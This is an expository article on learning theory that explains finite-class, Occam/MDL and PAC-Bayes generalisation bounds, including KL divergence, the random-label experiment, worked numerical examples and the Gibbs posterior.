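# PAC-Bayes and minimum description length: how they measure the complexity of learning a function and bound its error

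## What is a generalisation bound, and what does "complexity" mean in one?

In machine learning, a learner takes examples of a task and returns a function that fits them, such as a spam filter built from labelled emails. A generalisation bound is a theorem that limits how much worse the function can do on new examples than on the ones it learned from. Most such bounds contain a term for complexity, and they differ mainly in what that term measures. PAC-Bayes and minimum description length (MDL) both measure complexity as an amount of information. PAC-Bayes measures how far the data moved the learner from a distribution over functions chosen in advance, while MDL counts the bits needed to write down what was learned. "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", a term from the computer scientist Leslie Valiant. Jorma Rissanen proposed MDL in 1978, and David McAllester gave PAC-Bayes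 its name about twenty years later. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund, 2024) counts both among the origins of bounds that use information in this way.

### Risk and the generalisation gap

An example is an input with its label, such as an email marked "spam" or "not spam". The standard theory assumes that every example, including future ones, comes independently from one unknown distribution D. This is a strong assumption. In *Statistical Learning Theory*, von Luxburg and Schölkopf (2008) consider it safe for handwritten digits collected from many writers, but not for drug discovery, where researchers hand-pick the compounds they test. The theory assumes nothing about D itself. The input need not determine the label. For example, if 60 per cent of people 1.70 metres tall are male, anyone who guesses their sex from height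 alone will be wrong at least 40 per cent of the time.

A loss scores a single prediction, here 0 for a correct label and 1 for a wrong one. The risk R(f) of a function f is its expected loss on a new example from D, and the empirical risk r(f) is its average loss on the n training examples. The generalisation gap is R(f) − r(f). A learner can compute r(f) but not R(f), so a limit on the gap is useful.

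A function can have a small gap and still have a large risk. A spam filter that passes every email will have about the same error rate on new emails as on old ones, so its gap is close to zero however much spam it lets through.

Training sets are random, and an unrepresentative one can mislead any learner. Bounds therefore come with a confidence parameter δ, the maximum probability of drawing a training set for which the bound fails. With δ = 0.05, the bound holds for at least 95 per cent of training sets drawn from D.

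### The bound for a finite class

The simplest bound takes a few lines to derive. The steps here are those of Alquier (2021), in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*. Start with one function f, picked before anyone sees the data. Its losses on the training set are n independent numbers between 0 and 1 with mean R(f), and Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the average of such numbers strays from its mean. For any t > 0,

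E[exp(tn(R(f) − r(f)))] ≤ exp(nt²/8).

Markov's inequality, by which a non-negative quantity exceeds c times its mean with probability at most 1/c, turns this into a statement about the gap:

Pr(R(f) − r(f) > s) ≤ exp(nt²/8 − tns).

The right-hand side is smallest at t = 4s, where it equals exp(−2ns²). Setting that equal to δ and solving for s gives a gap of at most √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)). For 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, this bound is about 0.012.

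The argument fails once the learner picks f because it fits the data. Suppose the labels are coin flips, so that every function has a risk of one half, and 1,024 functions guess independently. On ten examples, each function has a 1 in 1,024 chance of a perfect score, but the chance that at least one gets a perfect score is about 63 per cent. A learner that picks the best scorer will therefore often choose a function with an empirical risk of zero and a risk of one half.

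The repair is the union bound: the probability that at least one of several events happens is no more than the sum of their probabilities. If the learner chooses from a class H of |H| functions, the probability that any of them has a gap above s is at most |H| exp(−2ns²). Setting this equal to δ gives the finite-class bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, every function in H satisfies

R(f) − r(f) ≤ √((ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)).

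Because the limit holds for all the functions simultaneously, it holds for whichever one the learner returns, however it chose it. With 2²⁰ functions (a little over a million), n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, ln|H| is 13.86 and ln(1/δ) is 3.00. Their sum divided by 20,000 is 0.00084, whose square root is about 0.029. So a function that errs on 5 per cent of its training examples has, with 95 per cent confidence, a risk below 8 per cent. Letting the learner choose freely among a million functions raises the limit on the gap only to 0.029, from 0.012 for a single function fixed in advance.

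The limit grows slowly with the size of the class because it depends on the logarithm of that size. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* that a class a million times larger adds only about 20 to the base-2 logarithm. In the example above, that would raise the limit from 0.029 to 0.039.

Neural networks are too large for even this bound to be useful. *Basics of generalization theory*, a chapter of lecture notes on deep learning, treats a network with k weights, each stored as an 8-bit integer, as a member of a class of at most 2^(8k) functions. With 10,000 examples and two equally common labels, the limit on the gap reaches 0.5, the risk of a coin flip, at about 900 weights. The bound is then vacuous, meaning that it guarantees nothing better than guessing.

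An easier way to estimate the risk, also given in the lecture notes, is to test the function on examples held out from training. The function was chosen without these examples, so the single-function limit applies, and 10,000 of them give the 0.012 from above whatever the size of the class. According to the notes, the purpose of generalisation theory is instead to understand how the architecture, the training algorithm and the data lead to a small gap. For that purpose, it matters what the complexity term measures as well as how small it is.

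### Measures of a whole class, and the random-label experiment

A class with even one real-valued parameter can contain infinitely many functions, in which case ln|H| is infinite and gives no useful bound. The two best-known replacements are based on the outputs that functions in the class can produce on a finite set of inputs.

The VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set of inputs on which the functions in the class can produce every possible labelling. For example, the functions that label a number positive when it exceeds some threshold have VC dimension 1. They can label a single point either way, but no threshold makes the left of two points positive and the right one negative. A finite VC dimension is necessary and sufficient to guarantee that, with enough data, all the gaps in the class become small whatever D is.

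Rademacher complexity measures how well a class fits noise. To compute it, we label each of the n inputs +1 or −1 by coin toss, find the function in the class that agrees best with those labels, and average its agreement over many rounds. A value near 1 means that the class can fit almost any labelling. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf bound the gap by twice this number plus the single-function term √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)). They also note the standing criticism that bounds on a whole class are set by its worst function, while sensible learners tend not to pick that one.

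This criticism was decisive for large neural networks. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained standard image classifiers on CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, then trained them again with the same settings after replacing every training label with a random one. The table gives their results without data augmentation or weight decay, two common techniques against overfitting. The last two networks are fully connected, the first with three hidden layers and the second with one.

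| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (small version) | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Alexnet | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| One hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

All four networks reached 100 per cent training accuracy on the true labels. When Zhang and colleagues randomised a growing share of the labels, the networks still fitted the training set perfectly, but test error rose steadily towards 90 per cent, the error rate of random guessing. On ImageNet, a much larger dataset, a network fitted 95.20 per cent of about a million random labels drawn from 1,000 categories.

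Class measures depend only on the class of functions, the number of examples and the images, which were the same in both runs. Any bound that depends only on these must therefore be the same for both. It must be at least about 0.90, because that was the Inception network's gap on random labels, even though the actual gap on the true labels was 0.14.

Bounding only the part of the class that training can reach does not help either. As *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains, if that part were simple, its functions could not have fitted the random labels in the experiment. The classical theorems remain true, but they offer no useful guarantee for a class like this.

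Language models can also store noise. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) reports that transformers, the networks behind today's language models, stored between 3.5 and 3.6 bits per parameter when trained on purely random data. At that rate, a model with 8 million parameters stores about 28 million bits of data that has no pattern to generalise from. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) reports that larger transformers memorise random binary sequences after seeing them fewer times, and that large ones can memorise them after seeing them once.

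### The class, the learned function and the target

ln|H|, VC dimension and Rademacher complexity all belong to a class of functions. Complexity can also belong to the function the learner returns, or to the target, meaning the rule that actually produced the labels. The three can differ enormously.

Suppose two tables each assign a random label to every one of a million possible inputs. Each table takes a million bits to write out, but a class containing only these two is tiny: ln 2 is 0.69, and with 10,000 examples the gap is at most 0.014. If one of the tables is the target, about twenty random examples will almost certainly identify it. Sterkenburg and colleagues make the general point that a small class can consist entirely of complicated functions and keep its guarantee. Conversely, a function with a short formula can belong to a class that fits anything. The curves sin(αx) have a single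 parameter α, yet as a class of classifiers they have infinite VC dimension.

When a class of functions is too rich to give a useful bound, the obvious alternative is to measure the complexity of each function separately. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that this answers the random-label experiment. VC dimension and Rademacher complexity reflect all the noise a network could have fitted, while a PAC-Bayes bound, or an Occam bound based on a single function's description length, depends on the functions that training favours. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that the simplicity of a single function depends on the language used to describe it, and they know of no robust theorem that links it to generalisation. The two positions seem closer than they sound, because Wilson's bounds are theorems once a language has been fixed, but no theorem establishes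 which language will give short descriptions to the functions that fit real data.

The target's complexity affects the bound only indirectly. In Yang and colleagues' setting, the learner returns the shortest function that agrees with all the training labels. The target also agrees with them, so the learned function is never longer than the target, and a short target guarantees a small complexity term in the bound. But a short learned function doesn't imply a short target. A target might follow a simple rule except on a thousand rare inputs, none of which appeared in training. The learner would then return the simple rule, which would have low risk, but we couldn't infer the length of the list of exceptions from the length of the rule.

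### Codes, probabilities and KL divergence

Counting the bits in a function requires a code. MDL uses prefix codes, in which no codeword is the beginning of another. *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* gives the example a = 0, b = 10, c = 11. The string 01011 can only mean "abc", and a reader can decode it from left to right without commas between the codewords. If c were 01 instead, the code would no longer be a prefix code, and 010 could mean either "ab" or "ca".

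Short codewords are scarce, and Kraft's inequality says exactly how scarce. In the form given in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025), a prefix code with codeword lengths L₁, L₂, … exists if and only if

2^(−L₁) + 2^(−L₂) + … ≤ 1.

No prefix code can break this limit, because each codeword can be read as the first digits of a binary fraction and so covers an interval between 0 and 1. The codeword 0 covers the numbers from 0 up to ½, 10 covers those from ½ up to ¾, and 11 covers the rest. A codeword of length L covers an interval of length 2^(−L). No codeword begins another, so the intervals cannot overlap and their lengths add up to at most 1. Conversely, if a set of codeword lengths satisfies the inequality, the corresponding intervals can be placed side by side between 0 and 1 to give a prefix code.

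The numbers 2^(−L) therefore behave like probabilities. The code for a, b and c corresponds to the distribution ½, ¼, ¼. Conversely, any distribution P yields a code in which an item x takes −log₂ P(x) bits, rounded up to a whole number. MDL ignores the rounding. A uniform distribution over 2²⁰ functions gives each function a 20-bit code. This equals 13.86 nats, the unit for natural logarithms, and is the ln|H| in the worked example.

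The code must be chosen before seeing the data. Otherwise, anyone could devise a code that represents the string they saw as "1". With a code fixed in advance, the chance of shortening a random string of coin flips by more than 20 bits is less than one in a million.

A learner may also end up with a distribution over functions instead of a single one. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence gives the price of moving to a distribution Q from a distribution P:

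KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(f) log(Q(f)/P(f)).

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. In coding terms, it is the average number of extra bits used per item when the items come from Q but the code was built for P. If a, b and c occur with probabilities ½, ¼ and ¼, the code above uses 1.5 bits per symbol on average. A code built for three equally likely symbols uses log₂ 3, or about 1.585 bits, so the divergence is about 0.085 bits.

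If P is uniform over four functions and the data rule out two of them, leaving Q with probability ½ on each of the others, then KL(Q‖P) is log₂(½ ÷ ¼), or 1 bit. If the data had left only one function, the divergence would have been 2 bits, the full length of that function's codeword. The order of the two distributions matters, because KL(P‖Q) is infinite here, since P gives weight to functions that Q excludes. In a PAC-Bayes bound, KL(Q‖P) replaces ln|H|. The two are equal, at 13.86 nats, when P is uniform over the 2²⁰ functions of the earlier example and Q is concentrated on one of them.

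## How does a short description of a function limit its error?

The finite-class bound gives each of the |H| functions an equal share of δ, the permitted probability of a misleading training set. In an infinite class, every share would be zero. The Occam bound instead gives larger shares to functions with shorter descriptions. The limit on each function's gap then depends on the length of its description, not on the size of the class. The bound is named after Occam's razor, the maxim that simpler explanations are preferable.

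### Deriving the bound

The proof here follows Langford's *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* (2005). Choose a prefix code for functions before seeing the data, and let L(f) be the number of bits in the codeword for f. For a single function picked in advance, the gap exceeds √(ln(1/δ′)/(2n)) with probability at most δ′. This is true for every δ′ between 0 and 1, so each function can have its own. Set

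δ′ = δ × 2^(−L(f)).

A function with a 3-bit codeword gets an eighth of δ, and one with a 20-bit codeword gets about a millionth.

By the union bound, the probability that at least one function exceeds its limit is no more than the sum of these shares. By Kraft's inequality, the numbers 2^(−L(f)) add up to at most 1, so the shares add up to at most δ. Since ln(1/δ′) = L(f) ln 2 + ln(1/δ), it follows that with probability at least 1 − δ, every function in the code satisfies

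R(f) − r(f) ≤ √((L(f) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)).

If every codeword has log₂|H| bits, the bound reduces to the finite-class bound. A code can also assign codewords to infinitely many functions, such as all those that a programming language can express.

Langford puts "prior" in quotation marks when describing the weights 2^(−L(f)), because the proof works for any weights that sum to at most 1, whether or not they reflect anyone's beliefs. In the tutorial's example, a classifier always predicts "no rain" and is wrong on 38 of 100 days. If those were fresh test days, its risk would lie between 0.26 and 0.50 with 90 per cent confidence. If the learner used the same 100 days to choose the classifier, and gave it a prior weight of 0.1 before seeing the data, the interval would widen to between 0.22 and 0.54.

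Langford also proves that the bound is sometimes tight. In the proof, each function reads a different bit of the input, the functions err independently, and each errs just often enough to reach its limit. The probability that some function reaches or exceeds its limit is then at least δ − δ², almost the full δ that the bound allows. The construction needs independence because functions that make similar mistakes tend to fail on the same training sets, which the union bound counts repeatedly. If all the functions were identical, the limit for a single function would apply to all of them.

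### Functions with no training errors

A stronger bound holds for a function that fits every training example. If its risk is above ε, it gets all n examples right with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is no more than e^(−εn). Setting this equal to δ × 2^(−L(f)) and summing over functions as before gives, for every function with r(f) = 0,

R(f) ≤ (L(f) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n.

The square root disappears because error counts vary less when errors are rare. Hoeffding's inequality doesn't use this, because it must also hold when the risk is one half, where the variance is greatest.

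Many learned functions make a few training errors. For these, Langford gives an intermediate form. Writing x for (L(f) ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/n, it is

R(f) ≤ r(f) + √(2x r(f)) + 2x.

The zero-error result goes back to *Occam's razor* (1987), in which Blumer, Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and Warmuth studied which functions a computer can learn in a reasonable time. Finding the shortest function that fits the data is NP-hard for some classes, so nobody expects a fast method that always works. Blumer and colleagues showed that a nearly shortest function is good enough. Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025) explain in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms* that an "Occam algorithm" may return a function of up to Lᶜn^α bits, where L is the length of the target, c is at least 1 and α is less than 1. The description may therefore grow with the amount of data, n, but it must grow more slowly.

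### The bounds in numbers

The table gives both limits for 60,000 examples and δ = 0.05.

| Description length | Limit on the gap | Limit on the risk with no training errors |
|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | 0.012 | 0.0003 |
| 1,000 bits | 0.076 | 0.012 |
| 10,000 bits | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| 43,000 bits | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 32,000,000 bits | 13.6 | 370 |

A thousand bits is 125 characters of plain text. If a classifier of that length misclassifies 1 per cent of its training examples, the square-root bound limits its risk to 0.086 and the intermediate form to 0.048.

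With two equally common labels, both limits reach one half, the error rate of guessing, when the description is about 43,000 bits long. For a function with no training errors, the limit gets there this early partly because it replaces (1 − ε)ⁿ with e^(−εn). Without that approximation, the limit on the risk reaches one half when L(f) + log₂(1/δ) = n, which here happens at 59,996 bits. So a function that reproduces all the labels has a better guarantee than guessing only if its description is at least five bits shorter than the 60,000 bits needed to list the labels one by one.

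A lookup table fails this test. In the chapter *Occam's Razor* of their textbook *An Introduction to Computational Learning Theory* (1994), Kearns and Vazirani point out that a learner can always fit the data by storing every example in a table and answering "no" to everything else. This table is longer than the list of labels because it also stores the inputs, and we wouldn't expect it to predict the labels of new examples.

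The last row of the table describes a neural network with a million weights of 32 bits each. Even at one bit per weight, the limit on its gap would be 2.4. For the limit to fall below 0.5, the description would have to average less than 0.044 bits per weight, so any useful bound for a large network requires a much shorter description of what it learned.

### How many examples does a short target need?

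So far, L(f) has been the length of the function that the learner returned. For a statement about the target, suppose that the labels contain no noise and that the target has a codeword of L bits. As in Yang and colleagues' setting, a learner that returns the shortest consistent function will then return one of at most L bits. By the zero-error bound, the risk of that function is at most ε once

n ≥ (L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

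For a 1,000-bit target, with ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this comes to about 70,000 examples. Since ln 2 is about 0.7, L/ε is a reasonable rule of thumb.

Pinon, Jungers and Delvenne (2022), in *PAC-Learning Gains of Turing Machines over Circuits and Neural Networks*, show that a requirement of this form is tight up to a constant factor on some problems. Other problems need far fewer examples, such as the earlier target that followed a simple rule except on a thousand rare inputs. Roughly L/ε examples are therefore enough, but a long description does not prove that a task is hard.

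Sakakibara notes in *Occam Algorithms for Learning from Noisy Examples* that the results of the 1980s depend strongly on perfect data. When labels are noisy, there may be no accurate function, so the usual aim is to do almost as well as the best function available. This setting is called agnostic learning, and Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026) describe it in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*.

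Let g be any function of L bits, and let pen(f) be the square-root term in the Occam bound. Suppose that the learner returns the function f* with the smallest sum of empirical risk and pen. Then

R(f*) ≤ r(f*) + pen(f*) ≤ r(g) + pen(g) ≤ R(g) + pen(g) + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

The first inequality follows from the Occam bound. The middle inequality holds because f* has the smallest sum, and the last is Hoeffding's inequality applied to g alone. The chain fails with probability at most 2δ.

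The number of examples now grows with L/ε² instead of L/ε. By this argument, it takes about 4 million examples to come within 0.01 of the risk of a 1,000-bit function, compared with 70,000 in the noiseless case. When R(g) is small but not zero, the intermediate form gives a number between the two.

The function g can differ from the target. If a 1,000-bit function agrees with a million-bit target on 99 per cent of inputs, the learner can do nearly as well as that function, regardless of the target's length.

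The learner must also leave some labels unexplained to get a low limit on risk when labels are noisy. If one label in ten is wrong at random, recording which ones are wrong takes about 0.47 bits per example, or 28,000 bits for 60,000 examples. A 1,000-bit rule that errs on about 10 per cent of the training labels has a risk limit of about 0.18. Adding the record to the rule removes the training errors but raises the limit to about 0.34.

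### Does the choice of language make the bound arbitrary?

The length of a description can depend heavily on the code. Suppose that each example has 1,000 yes-or-no features and that the target is a rule made of requirements, such as "feature 12 is present and feature 700 is absent". One code records whether the rule requires, forbids or ignores each feature, so every rule takes 1,585 bits. Another gives the number of requirements in 10 bits and then lists them at 11 bits each, so a rule with five requirements takes 65 bits. To learn that rule with a risk of 0.01, the learner needs about 110,000 examples with the first code and 4,800 with the second. But a rule with 500 requirements would take 5,510 bits in the second code, over three times its length in the first.

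Finding the shortest list that fits the data is NP-hard in general, but Kearns and Vazirani describe a fast method that repeatedly adds whichever requirement excludes the most remaining negative examples. The resulting list is at most about ln n times as long as the target's. That would raise the number of examples needed from 4,800 to about 42,000, still well below 110,000. The learner can also use both codes by starting each codeword with one extra bit that shows which code follows. The five-requirement rule then takes 66 bits, and no rule takes more than 1,586.

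Kolmogorov complexity extends this idea to all codes that a computer can decode. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it in some fixed general-purpose programming language. Adding an interpreter for language B, written in language A, to the front of a program in B makes it a program in A. A function's complexity in A is therefore at most its complexity in B plus the length of the interpreter, which is the same for every function (the invariance theorem).

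The constant becomes negligible only with enough data. If the interpreter takes 10,000 bits, a function that takes 1,000 bits to describe in B may take 11,000 in A. That increase would raise the limit on its gap from 0.076 to 0.25 with 60,000 examples, and from 0.0024 to 0.0080 with 60 million. The theorem doesn't limit the size of the constant, so it is of little help for a dataset of fixed size.

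Kolmogorov complexity is also uncomputable. Suppose that some program could compute it for every string. A slightly longer program could then search through all strings in order and print the first one whose complexity, in bits, is above a number chosen to be larger than the searching program's own length. The searching program would then be a description of that string shorter than its shortest description, which is a contradiction. Limiting the running time of the programs makes the quantity computable in principle. But as Goldberg and colleagues explain, no efficient algorithm can compute it if secure one-way functions exist, as modern cryptography assumes.

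The Occam bound still holds for any description the learner has. Failing to find the shortest one only makes the limit looser, but it weakens the appeal to invariance. Keinath-Esmail and Louis cite a 2023 argument by Neth about ideal predictors based on Kolmogorov complexity. Neth argues that practical predictions require computable approximations, while the defence against language dependence applies only to the uncomputable ideal.

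Differences between languages can also grow with the size of the problem. Pinon and colleagues compared learners that return the shortest consistent Turing machine, a general-purpose model of a computer, with learners that return the shortest consistent logic circuit. They limited the machines' running time. For some functions, the circuit learner needs more examples by a factor that grows at least in proportion to the number of input bits. No such fixed interpreter can translate Turing machines into circuits, because a circuit has no loops and must spell out every repeated step. The circuit results also apply to simple neural networks that do not reuse weights.

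No language can give most functions short descriptions, just as no code fixed in advance can shorten most strings of coin flips. Choosing a code therefore means guessing which functions will fit the data. If the code gives short descriptions to functions unrelated to the task, the functions that do fit will have long ones, and the bound on their error will be true but vacuous.

The proof relies only on there being few short codewords, whether or not the functions they stand for are simple. *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* (Shalizi, 2010) gives an example in which someone numbers all possible classification rules and keeps only those whose number has the form m^(m^m), where m is a prime no larger than the number of training examples. With 60,000 examples, there are about 6,000 such rules. If one of them makes no training errors, its risk is below 0.0002 with 95 per cent confidence,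 even though most of the rules have enormous serial numbers. These rules have short descriptions, since the formula and the value of m identify each one. But 6,000 rules picked at random in advance would have the same guarantee, and almost none of them would have a short program.

Herrmann (2018), in *PAC Learning and Occam's Razor*, argues on similar grounds that the 1987 theorem does not justify a preference for simple hypotheses. A learner that considered equally many of the most complex hypotheses would need no more examples. Keinath-Esmail and Louis reply that such a learner has no general way to ensure its list includes a function that fits. Descriptions have a minimum length but no maximum, so a learner can start with the shortest and work upwards until it finds a function that fits. This is a practical advantage, but they agree with Herrmann that the theorem gives no reason to think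 simple hypotheses are more likely to be true. That seems right, because the proof assumes little about the functions.

We therefore need experiments to find out whether a code chosen in advance is useful. Langford tested a code that describes a classifier by the sequence of choices the learning algorithm made while building it. He computed Occam bounds using all the data for training and compared them with bounds computed by holding out 20 per cent of the data for testing. The Occam bounds were never vacuous, and they were better than the holdout bounds on some of the smaller datasets.

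## How does PAC-Bayes measure complexity with a distribution over functions?

The Occam bound grows with every bit in the learned function's description. A neural network's weights are real numbers, almost all of which have infinitely many digits. Rounding a million weights to 32 bits each makes the description finite, but the bound is then the useless 13.6 from the previous section. Many of those bits hardly affect the network's predictions, but a code for one exact weight vector has to include them.

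PAC-Bayes avoids counting these digits toward complexity by bounding the risk of a random predictor. The learner returns a distribution Q over functions, called the posterior. For each new input, the predictor draws a fresh function from Q and gives that function's answer. Its risk R(Q) and empirical risk r(Q) are the averages of R(f) and r(f) over Q. The complexity term is KL(Q‖P), where the prior P is a distribution over functions chosen before seeing the data.

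Suppose a function has a single weight and P is uniform between 0 and 1. If Q is uniform over an interval of width 1/8, KL(Q‖P) is ln 8, or 3 bits, wherever the interval lies. For an interval of width 1/1,024, it is 10 bits. The divergence grows without limit as the interval shrinks towards a single number, so the measured complexity depends on how precisely the learner needs to specify the weight.

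Langford, Seeger and Megiddo explain in *An Improved Predictive Accuracy Bound for Averaging Classifiers* that even a mixture of finitely many exact weight vectors has an infinite divergence from a continuous prior, so Q has to spread over a continuum. They expect this to do little harm in practice, because small shifts in the parameters usually change the predictions only slightly.

### Origins

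The idea goes back to *A PAC Analysis of a Bayesian Estimator* (Shawe-Taylor and Williamson, 1997). Its bound used the volume of a sphere that fits inside the version space, the set of parameter settings that agree with all the training data. A large sphere means that many neighbouring settings fit the data. According to Shawe-Taylor's slides *Data Dependent Priors in PAC-Bayes Bounds*, the result also depended on the number of dimensions.

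*Some PAC-Bayesian Theorems* (McAllester, 1998) covered learners that draw a function at random from any set U, in proportion to prior probability. The divergence is then ln(1/P(U)). If the functions that fit the data have a total prior probability of one in a thousand, drawing from them gives a divergence of 6.9 nats, even if the class is infinite. *PAC-Bayesian Model Averaging* (McAllester, 1999) extended the result to arbitrary posteriors, and *PAC-Bayesian Stochastic Model Selection* (McAllester, 2003) gave a more direct proof based on a suggestion by Robert Schapire.

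McAllester wanted to combine a Bayesian prior, which can express whatever the designer knows about the task, with a PAC guarantee, which holds even if that knowledge is wrong.

### Proving the bound

The learner chooses Q after seeing the data, so Hoeffding's inequality doesn't apply directly to Q. The proof first bounds an average under P, then converts that into a bound for Q. This version of the proof is from Alquier, who follows a method of Olivier Catoni.

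**Change of measure.** Let h assign a number to each function. For any Q,

E_Q[h] ≤ KL(Q‖P) + ln E_P[e^h].

To prove this, rewrite the average under P as an average under Q. Leaving out any functions to which Q gives no weight can only lower the total, so

E_P[e^h] ≥ E_Q[exp(h(f) − ln(Q(f)/P(f)))].

Since the exponential is convex, the average of exponentials is at least the exponential of the average (Jensen's inequality). The right-hand side is therefore at least exp(E_Q[h] − KL(Q‖P)), and taking logarithms gives the result. This inequality is one half of Donsker and Varadhan's formula. Intuitively, h can average much higher under Q than under P only if Q concentrates on functions where h is large, and the divergence measures that concentration.

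**Exponential moment.** For λ > 0, let h(f) = λ(R(f) − r(f)). Hoeffding's inequality with t = λ/n bounds the average of e^(h(f)) over training sets by exp(λ²/(8n)) for each fixed f. P does not depend on the training set, so we can average over functions and training sets in either order. The expectation of E_P[e^h] over training sets is therefore also at most exp(λ²/(8n)).

**Markov's inequality.** With probability at least 1 − δ, then, E_P[e^h] is no more than exp(λ²/(8n))/δ. Putting this into the change of measure and dividing by λ gives

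R(Q) ≤ r(Q) + λ/(8n) + (KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ))/λ.

The proof needs a high-probability bound on only one quantity, E_P[e^h], which does not depend on Q. When this quantity is small enough, the change of measure gives the inequality for every Q at once. A learner can therefore try thousands of posteriors on the same data and keep the best, with no correction to the bound for the number tried. It can't choose P this way, because the proof swaps the average over P with the average over samples, which requires P to be independent of the sample.

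### Three forms of the bound

The inequality above, Catoni's linear form, requires the learner to fix λ in advance, but the best value, √(8n(KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ))), depends on Q and hence on the data. One remedy is to apply the bound to a short list of values and split δ equally between them. For n = 60,000, using the 12 powers of e from 1 to e¹¹ adds only ln 12, or about 2.5 nats, to the divergence.

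McAllester's square-root form has no λ. In the 2003 version, with probability at least 1 − δ, every Q satisfies

R(Q) ≤ r(Q) + √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ) + ln n + 2) / (2n − 1)).

This form is the easiest to compare with the Occam bound. Suppose the class is countable and P(f) = 2^(−L(f)), with a dummy function added if these weights total less than 1. If Q puts all its weight on one function f, the divergence is ln(1/P(f)), or L(f) ln 2, and the result is the Occam bound apart from the small terms ln n + 2 and −1. For a 1,000-bit function and 60,000 examples, the limit on the gap is 0.077, compared with 0.076 from the Occam bound.

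The third form uses the divergence between two biased coins, one of which lands heads with probability q and the other with probability p:

kl(q‖p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

Langford and Seeger proved the first version of this form, and Maurer (2004), in *A Note on the PAC Bayesian Theorem*, improved it to

kl(r(Q)‖R(Q)) ≤ (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / n.

The proof follows the same steps with h(f) = n·kl(r(f)‖R(f)). For a function with risk R, the probability of exactly k training errors contains the factor R^k (1 − R)^(n−k). The exponential e^h has the same factor in its denominator, so R cancels and the expectation of e^h is the same for every function with a risk strictly between 0 and 1. Maurer shows that this expectation lies between √n and 2√n when n is at least 8, and a convexity argument extends the upper limit to losses between 0 and 1. Because of the lower limit, this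 method of proof cannot remove the √n from the bound.

The kl form bounds the risk by the largest p for which kl(r(Q)‖p) does not exceed the right-hand side. This p has no simple formula, but a computer can find it by repeatedly halving an interval. *Deep Actor-Critics with Tight Risk Certificates* (2025) uses this form.

Suppose that a random predictor errs on 2 per cent of 60,000 training examples, that KL(Q‖P) is 5,000 nats and that δ = 0.05. The term ln(2√n/δ) is 9.2, so the right-hand side is 5,009.2/60,000, or 0.0835. The largest p that satisfies the bound is about 0.134. Pinsker's inequality, kl(q‖p) ≥ 2(p − q)², is easier to use but gives a looser limit of 0.02 + √(0.0835/2), or about 0.224. The table compares these limits with those from the other forms.

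| Form | Limit on the risk |
|---|---|
| kl form | 0.134 |
| Square-root relaxation of the kl form | 0.224 |
| McAllester's square-root form | 0.224 |
| Linear form, if λ happened to be the best value (about 49,000) | 0.224 |
| Linear form, best λ from the list of 12 | 0.228 |

The kl form is tighter because, like the zero-error Occam bound, it uses the lower variance of rare errors. With no training errors, it would give a bound of 0.080, compared with 0.204 for its square-root relaxation.

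The linear form can also take the lower variance into account. Catoni (2007), in *Pac-Bayesian Supervised Classification*, proved the sharper version

R(Q) ≤ (1 − exp(−(λ r(Q) + KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ))/n)) / (1 − e^(−λ/n)).

With λ = 120,000, this also gives 0.134, but only if the learner chose a suitable λ in advance. *On the role of data in PAC-Bayes bounds* (2020) describes Maurer's form as behaving like a linear bound that holds for all such parameters at once, with an extra term of (ln √n)/n. Here ln √n is 5.5 nats, out of about 5,000. The kl form is therefore a good choice for computing a final limit, while the linear form is more useful for designing a learner because we can write down the posterior that minimises it.

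### The Gibbs posterior

For a fixed λ, minimising the linear form means minimising r(Q) + KL(Q‖P)/λ. The change of measure with h = −λr shows that no posterior can take this sum below −(1/λ) ln E_P[e^(−λr)]. Jensen's inequality becomes an equality when the quantity inside the exponential is the same for every function, so the minimum occurs at

Q(f) ∝ P(f) e^(−λ r(f)).

This is the Gibbs posterior, named after distributions in statistical mechanics, where 1/λ corresponds to temperature. At λ = 0 it equals the prior, and as λ grows it concentrates on the functions with the fewest training errors. It resembles Bayes' rule with e^(−λr) in place of the likelihood, and Guedj (2019) calls such replacements "generalised Bayes".

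The minimiser can give most of its probability to functions other than the one that fits best. Suppose P is uniform over 1,024 functions and there are 100 training examples. One function makes no errors and each of the others makes five. With λ = 100, each of the others has e^(−5), or 0.0067, times the weight of the perfect function, but there are 1,023 of them. The Gibbs posterior therefore gives the perfect function a probability of about 13 per cent. The sum r(Q) + KL(Q‖P)/λ is 0.049 for the Gibbs posterior, compared with 0.069 for a posterior that uses only the perfect function.

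The optimal posterior for the square-root form is also a Gibbs distribution, as McAllester proved for finite classes. He also showed that, under mild conditions, a simpler posterior is nearly as good for a continuous loss. This posterior is the prior restricted to functions whose empirical risk lies in a narrow band just above some value. Its divergence from the prior is the logarithm of one over the prior probability of that band, so it depends on how rare well-fitting functions are under P rather than on how many functions the class contains.

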